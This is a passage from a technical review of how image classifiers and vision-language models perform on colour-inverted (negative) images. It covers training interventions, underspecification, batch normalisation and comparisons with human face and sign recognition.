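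The first version also includes an experiment on adversarial training, which the second seems to drop. An adversarial example is an image with small, deliberately calculated changes that make a network choose the wrong label, and engineers can protect a network by training it on such images. Hosseini and Poovendran trained four networks this way on each dataset, letting pixel values change by at most 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. On MNIST negatives, the networks' accuracy ranged from 3.89% to 16.69%. On negative signs, accuracy rose with each increase in the limit, but only from 7.07% to 13.54%. Training against small changes thus gave little protection against inversion, which changes a pure black or white pixel by the full range of 1 and which an attacker can carry out without any knowledge of the network. They proposed the name "semantic adversarial example" for an altered image that people still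 recognise but the network doesn't.

An informal replication of the first version used the layers that the paper describes and filled in the missing details with common defaults. This network scored 99.10% on regular test digits and 47.64% on their negatives, about seven times the original figure. Kuo's LeNet-5 had scored 37.36% on negatives a year earlier. Published and informal scores on MNIST negatives therefore range from about 7% to 48% for networks trained only on unaltered regular digits, although all of these networks get about 99% of regular digits right.

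The replication tested the network on −x as well as 1 − x. Both reverse every edge, but −x turns light strokes into strokes of −1 and leaves the background at zero, as it was in training. If the bright background of 1 − x were the main difficulty, −x should be easier, but accuracy on −x was only 13.49%.

The filter formula suggests why. If a filter's response to a regular digit x is r, its response is S + 2b − r to 1 − x and 2b − r to −x, where S is the sum of the filter's weights and b is its bias.

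If its bias is small, a filter that was active on the regular digit will nearly always be inactive on −x. On 1 − x, the sum of the filter's weights, S, is added to its response, and if S is positive this may be enough to keep the filter active. The bright background may therefore have helped this network. It could hurt a network with different preprocessing or padding, so researchers who report a score for negatives need to state whether they inverted the images before or after normalising them.

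This spread makes any single score hard to interpret. The standard error of at most half a percentage point covers only the choice of test images, not the variation from retraining the network with different starting weights, another optimiser or fewer epochs. Training on regular digits puts almost no constraint on how a network classifies negatives, so networks that fit the training data equally well can differ in their accuracy on negatives.

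The same problem appears on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST. The seven-layer network of Hosseini and colleagues scored 13 points higher on CIFAR-10 negatives than the standard network in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, although their accuracy on regular photographs was the same to one decimal place. A gap of that size between two networks is therefore weak evidence that one design relies more on shape than the other. To compare designs, researchers would have to train several copies of each and report the mean and the spread, as Ritter and colleagues did with their fifteen copies of Inception.

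All of these convolutional networks lost a large part of their accuracy on negative images, and on MNIST they all lost more than half.

### Greyscale separates missing colour from reversed light

A fall in accuracy on colour negatives could come from the changed hues, the changed luminance or both. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) tested a ResNet-50, a much deeper network than the small VGGs, on both greyscale and negative versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. Its accuracy was about 92% on the original photographs, 87.7% in greyscale and 62.8% on negatives.

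Greyscale removes hue but leaves light areas light and dark areas dark, so the loss of about 4 points shows how much the network depended on colour being present. Inversion caused a loss of about 29 points, so missing colour can explain only a small part of its effect.

The other 25 points have two possible causes. Inversion reverses luminance, which greyscale conversion doesn't. It also replaces each hue with its opposite, and a wrong colour may do more harm than no colour. A ship on blue water becomes a ship on orange, and the network might have learned to associate orange with something else. Luminance is the more likely cause, given the results for the grey traffic signs, which have no hue to reverse. To settle the question for CIFAR-10, one could invert the greyscale photographs, or reverse only the colour and leave the luminance unchanged.

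Wang and colleagues developed a training method called patch-wise adversarial regularisation, which discourages a network from using local cues such as a patch of colour or texture. At each position, a small side classifier predicts the label of the whole image from the early-layer features at that position alone. The main network is trained to make these predictions fail while still getting the final label right, so it has to combine information from different parts of the image.

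The variant with a more powerful side classifier did best on negatives, at 67.6%. The basic version reached 66.2%, but a variant that applied the penalty one layer higher got 62.7%, no better than the ordinary ResNet. A rival method, DANN, reached only 64.3% despite the advantage of training on unlabelled test images. These are single scores, so the same worry applies as with the MNIST figures, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the improvements could look small.

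The side classifier's results may partly explain what goes wrong. In the ordinary network, it classified about 20% of regular test images correctly from single positions, twice the chance level, but only about 5% of colour-altered images, half the chance level. Local colour in the altered images therefore misled it towards wrong classes. After training with the penalty, the figures were 15% and 8%, so local cues helped less on regular images and misled less on altered ones.

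Even so, the best variant recovered less than a fifth of the 29 points. If most of the loss came from local colour cues that suggest the wrong class, penalising those cues might have recovered more. Filters that respond to only one polarity would cause a loss that this penalty isn't designed to remove, since a network can use the whole image and still depend on which side of each edge is lighter. But the penalty only weakened the local cues, so the experiment can't rule out a larger role for colour.

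### Faces and people

Engineers have also considered inverting images to protect privacy. In *Campro*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024) wanted cameras to produce images in which software could still find people but couldn't identify them. As a first test, they inverted 1,000 photographs containing people from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes.

One test used FaceNet, a network that turns a face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person get similar lists. The similarity of two lists is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The average similarity between a face and its negative was 0.005. Only 1.6% of the negatives scored above 0.409, the usual threshold for treating two pictures as the same person.

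Comparing the network's output for an image with its output for the negative of that image tests polarity invariance more directly than measuring accuracy does. By this test, FaceNet is about as far from invariant as it could be. However, another network, MTCNN, first had to find and align each face. If it cropped a negative badly, FaceNet would have received a face that was misaligned as well as colour-inverted.

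Finding people in the negatives was much easier than identifying them. Zhu and colleagues ran YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, on the same photographs, and it missed about 30% of the people after inversion. In an example with two people, it still found the sharp one in front but missed the blurred one behind. The researchers compared only the number of detections before and after inversion, so false detections on the negatives could have offset some of the misses.

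The contrast makes sense if the two tasks use different information. Inversion preserves outlines, and a standing person has a distinctive one. Two faces have nearly the same outline and differ partly in shading, which inversion reverses. But the tasks also used different networks with different training sets, so the experiment can't show that the task caused the difference. Zhu and colleagues didn't use inversion in their final system, because anyone who knows about it can undo it with one subtraction. The system adjusts the camera's colour settings instead.

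### Negatives that occur in practice

Most of these tests use negatives made for the purpose, but some equipment produces them routinely. In DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, the lowest value in a grey image can stand for either black or white, and a field in the file records which. Software that ignores the field can pass a chest X-ray to a classifier as a negative. Thermal cameras often offer a similar choice between "white-hot", which shows warm objects as light, and "black-hot", which shows them as dark.

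A developer who knows which convention an image follows can invert it if necessary before classifying it. Otherwise, the developer has to measure how much accuracy their own system loses on negative images, because the losses found so far vary too widely to predict it, from a third of a network's accuracy to more than nine-tenths.

### ImageNet classifiers and vision-language models

The classifiers described so far distinguish a few dozen classes at most. Figures for inverted ImageNet photographs are hard to find for today's standard classifiers, vision transformers (networks that cut an image into patches and compare them with one another) and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The nearest result is from *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, in which the standard network lost about 41 points on Tiny ImageNet.

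General robustness tests don't always include inversion. In *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations*, Maheshwari (2022) applied rotations, shifts, noise, scaling, flips and blanked-out rectangles to the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, but not inversion. The results are still a useful comparison for scores on negatives. Turning the photographs upside down lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 24.6 percentage points, from 76.1% to 51.6%, and that of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 by 29.6 points.

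Turning a photograph upside down preserves its colours, its luminance and the shape of every object. It still lowers accuracy about as much as Wang and colleagues found for negatives, although on a different dataset. Presenting a picture in an unusual way can therefore be enough to cause a drop of 25 or 30 points, so the size of a drop doesn't identify its cause.

The best evidence on larger and more recent systems comes from vision-language models, which are given an image and a question and reply in text. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. All are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the largest commercial systems weren't included. The researchers altered the images in 49 ways and left the questions unchanged. Their main results are averages over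 nine of the models.

The tests used two sets of multiple-choice questions. Those in MMBench are mostly about what is visible in an image, and those in MMMU-Pro are university-level problems that come with figures. The table gives the average loss in percentage points for the alterations that can only be applied or not applied, with no range of strengths.

| Alteration | Loss on MMBench | Loss on MMMU-Pro |
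|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Swapping colour channels | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Equalising the histogram | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Mirroring left to right | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Inversion | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Turning upside down | 10.3 | 4.2 |

The nine models answered about 88% of the questions correctly with the regular MMBench images and about 78% with the negatives. Saxena and colleagues call a loss of more than 10 points catastrophic, and inversion only just exceeds that threshold. The loss is mild compared with those of LeNet-5 and the traffic-sign networks, but much larger than the loss from most changes to brightness or colour. Severe darkening, for instance, lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

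As with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, inversion lowered scores several times as much as greyscale did. Swapping the colour channels gives objects the wrong hues, as inversion does, but usually disturbs luminance much less, and it did no more harm than removing colour altogether. So on MMBench, wrong hues don't seem much worse than missing ones, and most of the loss from inversion probably comes from reversed luminance. The models also did badly on solarised images, in which only the pixels above a certain brightness are inverted. Even the mildest setting lowered scores by 5.6 points.

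Saxena and colleagues interpret the table differently. Because inversion lowered accuracy by 10.1 points on MMBench and only 1.4 on MMMU-Pro, they conclude that perception depends on absolute colour relationships while reasoning doesn't. Their control experiment suggests that much of the difference has a simpler explanation: the images contributed less to accuracy on MMMU-Pro, so inverting them could do less harm. Removing the images entirely lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, because the models could answer many of the MMMU-Pro questions from the text alone or couldn't answer them even with the image.

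Dividing each loss by the benefit of having the image corrects for this. By this measure, inversion removes about 22% of the benefit on MMBench and 12% on MMMU-Pro, so the sevenfold difference shrinks to less than twofold. Even that difference is uncertain because the MMMU-Pro sample had 532 questions, which gives a single model's accuracy a standard error of about 2 points. Averaging over nine models only partly reduces this error, since they all answer the same questions.

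The assumption that inversion leaves the right answer unchanged is also less reliable for question answering. If a question asks for the colour of a car or whether a scene takes place at night, a model that describes the negative accurately will be marked wrong. In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) argue that an image-search model isn't at fault when it fails because an alteration changed the image's category. Greyscale and swapped channels also spoil questions about colour, so colour questions probably account for no more than about 3 of the 10 points. Questions about light and dark are a separate problem, because only inversion reverses their answers.

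These models may also have seen negatives in training, whereas Hosseini and colleagues knew that their earlier networks had not. Vision-language models learn from enormous collections of images, many from the web, where film negatives, X-rays and white-on-black diagrams are common. Their smaller losses in accuracy could come from better use of shape, familiarity with such images, or help from the question and answer options.

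## What happens when training includes negative images

A network trained only on regular images may fail on negatives because it is unable to treat the two alike, or because nothing in its training required it to. Finding out which requires changing the training images rather than retesting the same network. Hosseini and colleagues did this in their 2018 study, which proposed accuracy on negatives as a measure of shape bias.

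Most of the experiments used a small VGG-style network with six convolutional layers followed by two fully connected hidden layers. It was trained on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and notMNIST, a collection of the letters A to J in many typefaces. Each result is an average over five runs.

### Three networks with the same score on regular digits

The first experiment compared three training sets. One contained only regular images. Another added the negatives with their correct labels. The third added the negatives with each label shifted up by one, so that a negative 3 was labelled 4 and a negative 9 was labelled 0. The table gives all three networks' scores against the original labels.

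| Training set | MNIST, regular | MNIST, negatives | CIFAR-10, regular | CIFAR-10, negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular images only | 99.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 38.7% |
| With correctly labelled negatives | 99.5% | 99.5% | 78.3% | 78.5% |
| With relabelled negatives | 99.5% | 0% | 75.4% | 4.2% |

The middle row shows that the same layers can classify both kinds of image equally well. Including negatives in training did not measurably lower accuracy on regular digits, and it lowered accuracy on regular photographs by 1.4 points. Fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units also learned to classify both kinds, but the linear classifier discussed earlier reached only about 15% accuracy when trained on both, even on its own training images.

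Relabelling the negatives guided the network to give colour more weight, as Hosseini and colleagues say, but the network must also recognise shapes, because it can only call a negative 3 a "4" if it has identified the 3. It gave the modified label to 99.5% of the negative digits. A network can therefore score 0% on negatives while recognising the shape of nearly every one, which is a serious problem for using that score to measure shape bias.

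The CIFAR-10 version also shows that a network can easily detect polarity and use it as a cue, even in tiny photographs of varied things. The network gave 75.7% of the negative photographs their modified label and 4.2% their original one. If it recognised the objects in that 4.2% but misjudged the polarity, it judged polarity correctly in about 95% of the negatives whose object it recognised (75.7/79.9).

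Negatives aren't inherently harder than regular images. In a 2017 study, Hosseini and colleagues trained some networks on negatives alone, and these did badly on regular images. When they trained a network on regular images and then on negatives alone, its accuracy on regular images fell.

### Underspecification

The three MNIST networks perform indistinguishably on the ordinary test set but completely differently on negatives. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) give a general account of such cases in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on new data from the training source. Those models may still behave differently on other data, and nothing in the procedure selects the one we want.

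If the training images are all regular, two networks that give the same outputs on them have the same training loss, even if they classify negatives differently. The starting weights, the architecture and the details of the optimiser then determine which network results from training.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which a model must use a misleading cue to be as accurate as possible on data from the training source. For example, a skin-cancer classifier might rely on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. If it ignored the marks, it would be less accurate on data from the same source. On MNIST, a model can ignore polarity without losing accuracy, so the failure on negative digits results from underspecification.

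One way to detect underspecification is to train copies of a model that differ only in their random seed. Fifty copies of ResNet-50 had a mean accuracy of 75.9% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A structural failure would have lowered every copy's accuracy by about the same amount.

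Hosseini and colleagues trained their three networks on different data, so the networks don't strictly meet this definition, which holds the training data fixed. *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* comes closer, because it trained ten copies of each network with different seeds. On CIFAR-10, the standard network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 points on regular photographs and 1.7 on negatives. The extra spread on negatives did not appear on Tiny ImageNet, where the figures were 0.8 and 0.7.

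Differences between random seeds are much smaller than the average drop in accuracy on negatives, which was 50 points on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training does not in principle determine how a network treats negatives, but in practice it strongly tends to produce networks that depend on polarity.

### Leaving out the negatives of one class

A network might do well on both kinds of image by learning the negative digits as ten extra patterns, unconnected to the regular ones. To check this, Hosseini and colleagues trained networks on all the regular images and on the negatives of nine classes, then tested them on negatives of the tenth. They repeated this for each class and averaged the results. They also ran the test with and without batch normalisation, a step that rescales each layer's responses.

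| Network | Batch normalisation | Trained on regular images only | With negatives of the other nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | No | 8% | 0% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Yes | 8% | 0% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | No | 12.2% | 0% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | Yes | 28.3% | 97.7% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | No | 21.4% | 15.6% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 38.7% | 75.8% |

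With batch normalisation, the convolutional network recognised nearly all the negatives of a digit whose negatives it had never seen. On CIFAR-10, the network mislabelled about a quarter of the held-out negatives. That result is less impressive than it looks beside the 78.5% in the earlier table. The negatives were made from the training photographs, and the network labelled all the regular versions correctly, so a polarity-invariant network would have scored 100%.

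The zeros need explaining, because random guessing would score 10%. Without batch normalisation, adding negatives of the other nine classes made the convolutional networks worse on the held-out class than adding none. The likely reason is that polarity had become evidence against that class. Suppose 9 is the held-out digit, and a classifier treats the shape s and the polarity of an image as two separate pieces of evidence. For a negative image, it would weigh 9 against 4 as

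P(9 | s, neg) / P(4 | s, neg) = [P(9) / P(4)] × [P(s | 9) / P(s | 4)] × [P(neg | 9) / P(neg | 4)].

In the training set, half of the 4s are negatives and none of the 9s are. The last factor is therefore 0 divided by ½, so the whole product is zero however much the image looks like a 9. The rules "a negative is never a 9" and "ignore polarity" both fit every training image, so the training data provide no evidence for one over the other. This makes 97.7% a more surprising result than 0%.

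Convolution is probably part of the reason. A small filter sees only a piece of a stroke, and a negative 9 consists of much the same pieces as a negative 4, 7 or 8. If the early layers learn to treat both polarities of those pieces alike, that helps with the 9 too. A unit in a fully connected network has a separate weight for every pixel of the digit, so what it learns from one digit needn't help with another. Fully connected networks can learn both polarities when they see both for every class, so their 0% reflects a failure to transfer what they learned from other digits rather than a lack of capacity.

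Hosseini and colleagues looked for this sharing in the network's feature maps. They gave two networks a regular 9 and its negative, and compared the outputs of the second convolutional layer. The maps for the two images differed in the network trained only on regular digits, but looked alike in the network also trained on negatives of 0 to 8. The comparison shows only the five most active maps out of 16, for one digit, so it illustrates the sharing but doesn't measure it. Sharing by the second layer is still plausible, because one layer can respond to both polarities of an edge and the next can combine the responses, which cancels the edge's sign.

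The number of classes with negatives also matters. In another experiment, Hosseini and colleagues used 10,000 negative images in each version, drawn from digits 0 to 3 in one and 0 to 7 in the other. Drawing from more digits gave higher accuracy on negatives of the excluded digits. More classes might help the network find features that work for any stroke, or they might mean that an image being negative reveals less about its label. The excluded digits also differed between the two versions, which could account for some of the gap.

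### Why batch normalisation might matter

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the method to speed up training. During training, a network processes images in small groups called mini-batches. For each filter, batch normalisation takes the responses x across the mini-batch and computes

x̂ = (x − mean) / √(variance + ε), followed by y = γx̂ + β.

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β along with its other weights, so it can restore any useful scale and offset. After training, the network uses a fixed mean and variance estimated from the training data instead of those of the current mini-batch, so its output for an image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

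Hosseini and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation helps because it reduces "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of each layer's inputs. They argue that a network has a similar problem when it is given a different kind of image at test time. But Ioffe and Szegedy used the term for changes during training, as earlier layers' weights change. At test time batch normalisation applies a fixed correction, which doesn't adapt to a negative. The explanation is doubtful even for ordinary training. *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) found no link between the method's benefits and a reduction in internal covariate shift, and attributed them to a smoother loss, which is easier to minimise.

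The test-time correction only multiplies and adds, so it can be absorbed into the filter's weights and bias. Ignoring possible complications at the image border, every trained network with batch normalisation therefore has an exact equivalent without it. The network that scored 0% on held-out negative digits could have represented the function that scored 97.7%. If Hosseini and colleagues used the standard test-time procedure, batch normalisation changed which function training found, but not which functions the network could represent.

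One possible mechanism follows from the filter formula. If a filter's response to an image is r, its response to the negative is S + 2b − r, where S is the sum of the filter's weights and b is its bias. If the training set contains the negative of every image, the filter's mean response is exactly (S + 2b)/2, and batch normalisation subtracts that mean. This leaves u = r − (S + 2b)/2 for the image and −u for the negative, even if the filter's weights don't sum to zero. Two filters with opposite weights can then form the absolute value |u|, which is the same for an image and its negative, without having to learn a particular bias. If the negatives of one class are left out, the mean moves only a little.

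This conjecture would be easy to test. One could subtract 0.5 from every pixel, so that inversion exactly flips the sign of the input, and run the held-out-class test without batch normalisation. If centring is what matters, much of the benefit should return. Centring can't be sufficient by itself, since the fully connected networks scored 0% even with batch normalisation.

Adding L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, or dropout, which switches off random units during training, made no difference to results on the held-out test. Both methods usually reduce overfitting, so reduced overfitting probably does not fully explain the effect of batch normalisation on negatives.

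### Learning about negative digits from letters

Hosseini and colleagues next removed all negative digits from training. They trained one network on regular digits and on both regular and negative letters, using 20 labels, one for each digit and each letter. It correctly labelled 99.8% of the negatives of its training digits, compared with 29.1% for a network trained without the letters.

In this training set every negative was a letter, so the rule "a negative is never a digit" would have fitted the data. A second version removed that shortcut by giving digits and letters the same ten labels (A shared a label with 0, and so on), so that negatives occurred under every label. The accuracy on negative digits was again 99.8%, so the network with 20 labels apparently hadn't relied on the shortcut.

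A few negative examples in training can be worse than none. Accuracy on negative digits was 28.3% with no negative letters in the training set, 0% with 10 to 100, and 99% with 10,000. When there were only a few, the network seems to have handled them as a special case, for example by treating a bright background as the sign of a letter. With thousands, it has to tell ten negative letters apart in many typefaces, and reusing the features it already has for regular letters may be easier. Counting how many negative digits the network labelled as letters at each stage would test this explanation.

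Training on regular and negative letters first also helps a network recognise negative digits. Hosseini and colleagues trained a network for 100 epochs on both kinds of letters, then for another 100 on regular digits alone. It scored 95.4% on negative digits, so it still mostly treated the two polarities alike, although nothing in the second phase trained it to do so.

They repeated the training with the labels of the negative letters shifted by one. The resulting network scored about 30% on negative digits, roughly the same as a network trained from a random start. The two letter-trained networks had been given the same negative letters for the same number of epochs. So the benefit depended on each letter keeping its label when its image was inverted, and exposure to negatives alone wasn't enough.

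Accuracy isn't a useful measure during the first phase, because the network doesn't yet have labels for digits. Hosseini and colleagues therefore also compared the network's outputs for an image and its negative directly. If P(X) is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the labels for image X, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

D_KL(P(X) || P(1 − X)) = Σ_i P(X)_i log [P(X)_i / P(1 − X)_i].

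The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero if the classifier gives an image and its negative the same label probabilities, and positive otherwise. With two labels, probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) for the image and (0.5, 0.5) for the negative give 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. The researchers averaged this divergence over all pairs of regular and negative digits.

The average KL divergence was already low while the network was training on correctly labelled letters, before it had trained on any digits. With relabelled letters it was much higher throughout. The network had therefore learned something close to polarity invariance for digits from letters alone. KL divergence needs to be read together with accuracy, because a network that gives every image the same probabilities would also score zero.

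Two control experiments used random images, in which every pixel value was drawn independently between 0 and 1 and the label was arbitrary. Adding random images and their negatives to the regular digits left accuracy on negative digits at about 30%. Training on images paired with their negatives under the same label is therefore not enough for a classifier to recognise negative digits, and the images also need to contain strokes or edges like those of the digits.

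In the other control, the network trained on regular and negative letters and on random images without their negatives. It then scored 10%, which is chance, on negatives of the random images. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that networks generalise only structure. The network had learned to ignore polarity in letter-like images but still depended on it in noise, so its invariance was limited. If its first layers had discarded polarity for every input, it would have given each random image and its negative the same label, and so classified the negatives correctly.

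### Whether invariance carries over in other settings

Ten digits and ten letters are a narrow basis for general claims. Zaidi, Boix and colleagues ran a similar test in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?* (2020), using FaceScrub, which has over 50,000 photographs of 388 people. They trained a version of AlexNet on regular photographs of everyone and transformed photographs of only some people. They then tested it on transformed photographs of the others, and varied how many people were in the transformed training set. Their twelve transformations included shifting the hue by 180°, inverting the contrast, blurring, adding noise and rotating the image.

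When only a few people appeared transformed in training, the network was almost perfect on transformed photographs of those people but poor on those of everyone else, whom it mostly mistook for one of the few. This is direct evidence that a network can use a transformation as a feature of certain classes, which is the explanation suggested above for the zeros on MNIST. As more people appeared transformed in training, accuracy on the rest went up.

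Accuracy on people whose transformed images were left out of training rose faster for some transformations than for others. For hue rotation and greyscale, including transformed images of a few people was enough, partly because the network already coped fairly well with changed colours. Zaidi and colleagues group contrast inversion with blurring and other filters, and for this group accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of people whose transformed images were included. Training on rotated images of some people hardly improved accuracy on rotated images of others. A full negative combines a half turn of hue with reversed luminance, so the ranking fits the earlier evidence that luminance is the harder part. However, the result for the filter group isn't specific to inversion.

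They also measured invariance inside the network. If a unit has output f(x) for an image and f(T(x)) for its transformed version, its invariance for that image is

h = 1 − |f(T(x)) − f(x)| / (f(T(x)) + f(x)).

The invariance score h is 1 when a unit responds equally to an image and its transformed version, and 0 when it responds to only one of them. Averaging h over only the images that activated each unit kept silent units from counting as invariant. Networks could have hardly any invariance and still do well on classes they had seen transformed during training, but their accuracy on the other classes rose and fell with invariance. High accuracy on transformed images of familiar classes is therefore poor evidence of invariance, which is a good reason to prefer the held-out-class test to training and testing on negatives of every class.

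The FaceScrub network, an AlexNet, doesn't use batch normalisation, yet invariance still carried over between people. Zaidi and colleagues standardised the images after transforming them. If they used each image's own mean and standard deviation, inversion exactly reversed the sign of the input to the first layer. That would be consistent with the idea that centring is what matters, but the support is weak because the experiment used faces and a different architecture.

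Other studies are less encouraging. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) used 49 classes of handwritten Japanese characters, with 4,828 training images in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. They randomly rotated each image, changed the brightness of its background, or thickened or thinned its strokes. They measured invariance with the same kind of average KL divergence that Hosseini and colleagues used. Networks were much less invariant for small classes than for large ones under all three transformations. Showing the small classes more often narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

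Unlike the held-out digits, these small classes had some transformed images in training, but the network still didn't apply to them what it had learned from thousands of others. Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem by training a second network to imitate the transformations and apply them to small classes. Inversion doesn't require a second network, because one subtraction produces a negative of any image in any class.

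In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) explain theoretically why such transfer often fails. In their main experiment, they rotated MNIST digits to eight evenly spaced angles and left the upright pose of one digit out of training. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did much worse on the missing pose than on ordinary test images. Training for more than 1,000 epochs didn't help, but using more angles did. Their theory treats networks as infinitely wide, which makes them equivalent to a method that labels images using a fixed measure of their similarity to the training images. In this theory, transfer works only if the classes are far apart and the transformed versions of each image lie close together.

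This theory seems to predict poor transfer for inversion, because an image has only one other version, its negative, with nothing in between. The 97.7% accuracy on held-out negative digits is therefore an exception. This may be partly because the theory assumes fixed features, whereas the feature maps of Hosseini and colleagues changed when training included negatives. But ordinary networks of finite width also failed on the rotated digits, so this cannot be the full explanation. A network can cancel inversion at each point of the image separately by ignoring the sign of the edge there, but rotation moves strokes to new places, which no operation at a single point can undo. Perin and Deny note that transfer succeeds when the architecture already matches the symmetry.

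A related failure occurs in CLIP models. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on photographs and several other styles of picture, then tested them on sketches of certain classes. With no sketches in training, accuracy was 30.1%. Adding sketches of other classes lowered it slightly, to 28.1%. They suspected that the model had learned to classify any sketch as one of the classes it had seen sketched. So they replaced those sketches with sketches of things that weren't possible answers in the test, and accuracy rose to 36.9%.

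The replacements came from a different collection of sketches, so the improvement may not be due only to removing the shortcut. It is also smaller than the change from 0% to 97.7% on MNIST. But the pattern resembles the one in the held-out-class test, and it appears in a model trained with captions on a wide mixture of images. Sketches of the missing classes brought accuracy to 44.3%, so for CLIP too, sketches of other classes were only a partial substitute.

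### Building the invariance in

Engineers can also build polarity invariance into the architecture, as Le and Kayal did with the edge units in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*. These units recovered most of the accuracy lost on negatives but lost some accuracy on regular images. Le and Kayal also trained networks on copies of the photographs with randomly changed hue and saturation, which altered this trade-off.

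| First layer and training | CIFAR-10, regular | CIFAR-10, negatives | Tiny ImageNet, regular | Tiny ImageNet, negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.8% | 32.7% | 52.4% | 11.6% |
| Standard, with colour shifts | 82.3% | 51.3% | 48.6% | 19.7% |
| Edge units | 77.5% | 76.3% | 44.1% | 42.5% |
| Edge units, with colour shifts | 81.1% | 81.1% | 42.3% | 41.6% |

Training with colour shifts alone, a transformation related to inversion, raised the standard network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 negatives by nearly 19 points, but most of the drop in accuracy caused by inversion remained. Combining colour shifts with edge units eliminated the drop, and the resulting network scored only 1.7 points below the standard network on regular photographs.

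On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the same combination lowered accuracy by 10 points. Colour and polarity may carry real information about some of those classes, in which case the failure on negatives is partly structural in the sense of D'Amour and colleagues. Edge units discard both colour and polarity, so we can't tell from the table how much of the drop comes from losing each. The later layers may also be a poor fit for the new units, since engineers have tuned them for standard first layers.

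Le and Kayal also tested whether ordinary training produces edge detectors that ignore colour and polarity. They gave a standard VGG-16 network images of edges in random colours and patches of random noise, and checked how well each unit's output separated the two. In the first convolutional layer, the best units separated them correctly about 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. In the third layer, the best unit for most edge directions was correct more than 90% of the time. These figures are favourable because the researchers chose the best unit and threshold using the test data. Across the layers they examined, only 18% of units reached 75% accuracy.

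Ordinary training thus produces some of the parts that a polarity-invariant network needs, but the network as a whole still relies on units that respond to particular colours and polarities. Testing alone can't show whether the network could have learned to do better, because accuracy on negatives would be low either way. The interventions show that standard convolutional layers can represent polarity invariance for digits and, less completely, for photographs, but that training on regular images alone doesn't produce it.

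## How people and brains respond to negative images

The argument for expecting networks to recognise negatives depends on the premise that people usually can. Experiments on human vision support that premise for some kinds of image and contradict it for others.

### Ten people and a chart of signs

Hosseini and colleagues had ten people match German traffic signs. The participants saw a mixture of regular and negative images, some in colour and some in grey, and didn't know that any were negatives. In colour, their accuracy was 98.48% on regular images and 97.31% on negatives. In grey, it was 98.00% and 96.41%. The networks correctly classified only about one in eight negative signs.

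Inversion made the signs slightly harder for people to recognise. Their error rate rose from 1.52% to 2.69% in colour and from 2.00% to 3.59% in grey, an increase of nearly 80% in both cases. The sample was only ten people, and accuracy doesn't show whether they took longer over the negatives.

The chart of reference signs made the task easier because participants only had to find the closest match, without naming or remembering the sign. This is a reasonable way to compare people with a network, which also picks from a fixed list. But a person who notices that the colours are wrong can ignore them and search the chart for the sign with the same outline. A trained network can't change strategy in this way, because it applies the same filters to every image. Hosseini and colleagues suggested that Matching Networks, an architecture that compares a new image with a small set of examples, might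 come closer to what people do.

### Recognising faces in negatives

People find faces much harder to recognise in negative than signs. (Face researchers usually call the operation "negation" or "contrast reversal", because in their field "inversion" means turning a face upside down.) In *The role of surface pigmentation for recognition revealed by contrast reversal*, Vuong, Peissig and colleagues (2005) credit Galper with showing in 1970 that people recognise faces less well in photographic negatives. Galper thought this was because people can't read expressions accurately in a negative. But White found in 2001 that people identified expressions as well in negatives as in regular photographs, although the same people were worse at matching identities in negatives.

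*Brain regions involved in processing facial identity and expression are differentially selective* (Harris, Young and Andrews, 2014) reports a similar difference. Participants saw two faces one after the other, each for 0.9 seconds. In one run they reported whether both pictures showed the same person, and in another whether both showed the same expression. When both faces were regular, people made about the same number of errors on both questions. When one face was a negative, they made many more errors about identity but hardly any more about expression.

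The pictures were the same in both runs, so the difference must come from the question. People read expressions largely from the outlines of the mouth, eyes and eyebrows, which inversion preserves. To recognise who someone is, they also use the pattern of light and dark across the skin, and inversion reverses that pattern. Whether people can recognise a negative therefore depends on what they have to recognise as well as on the image.

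### Luminance and hue

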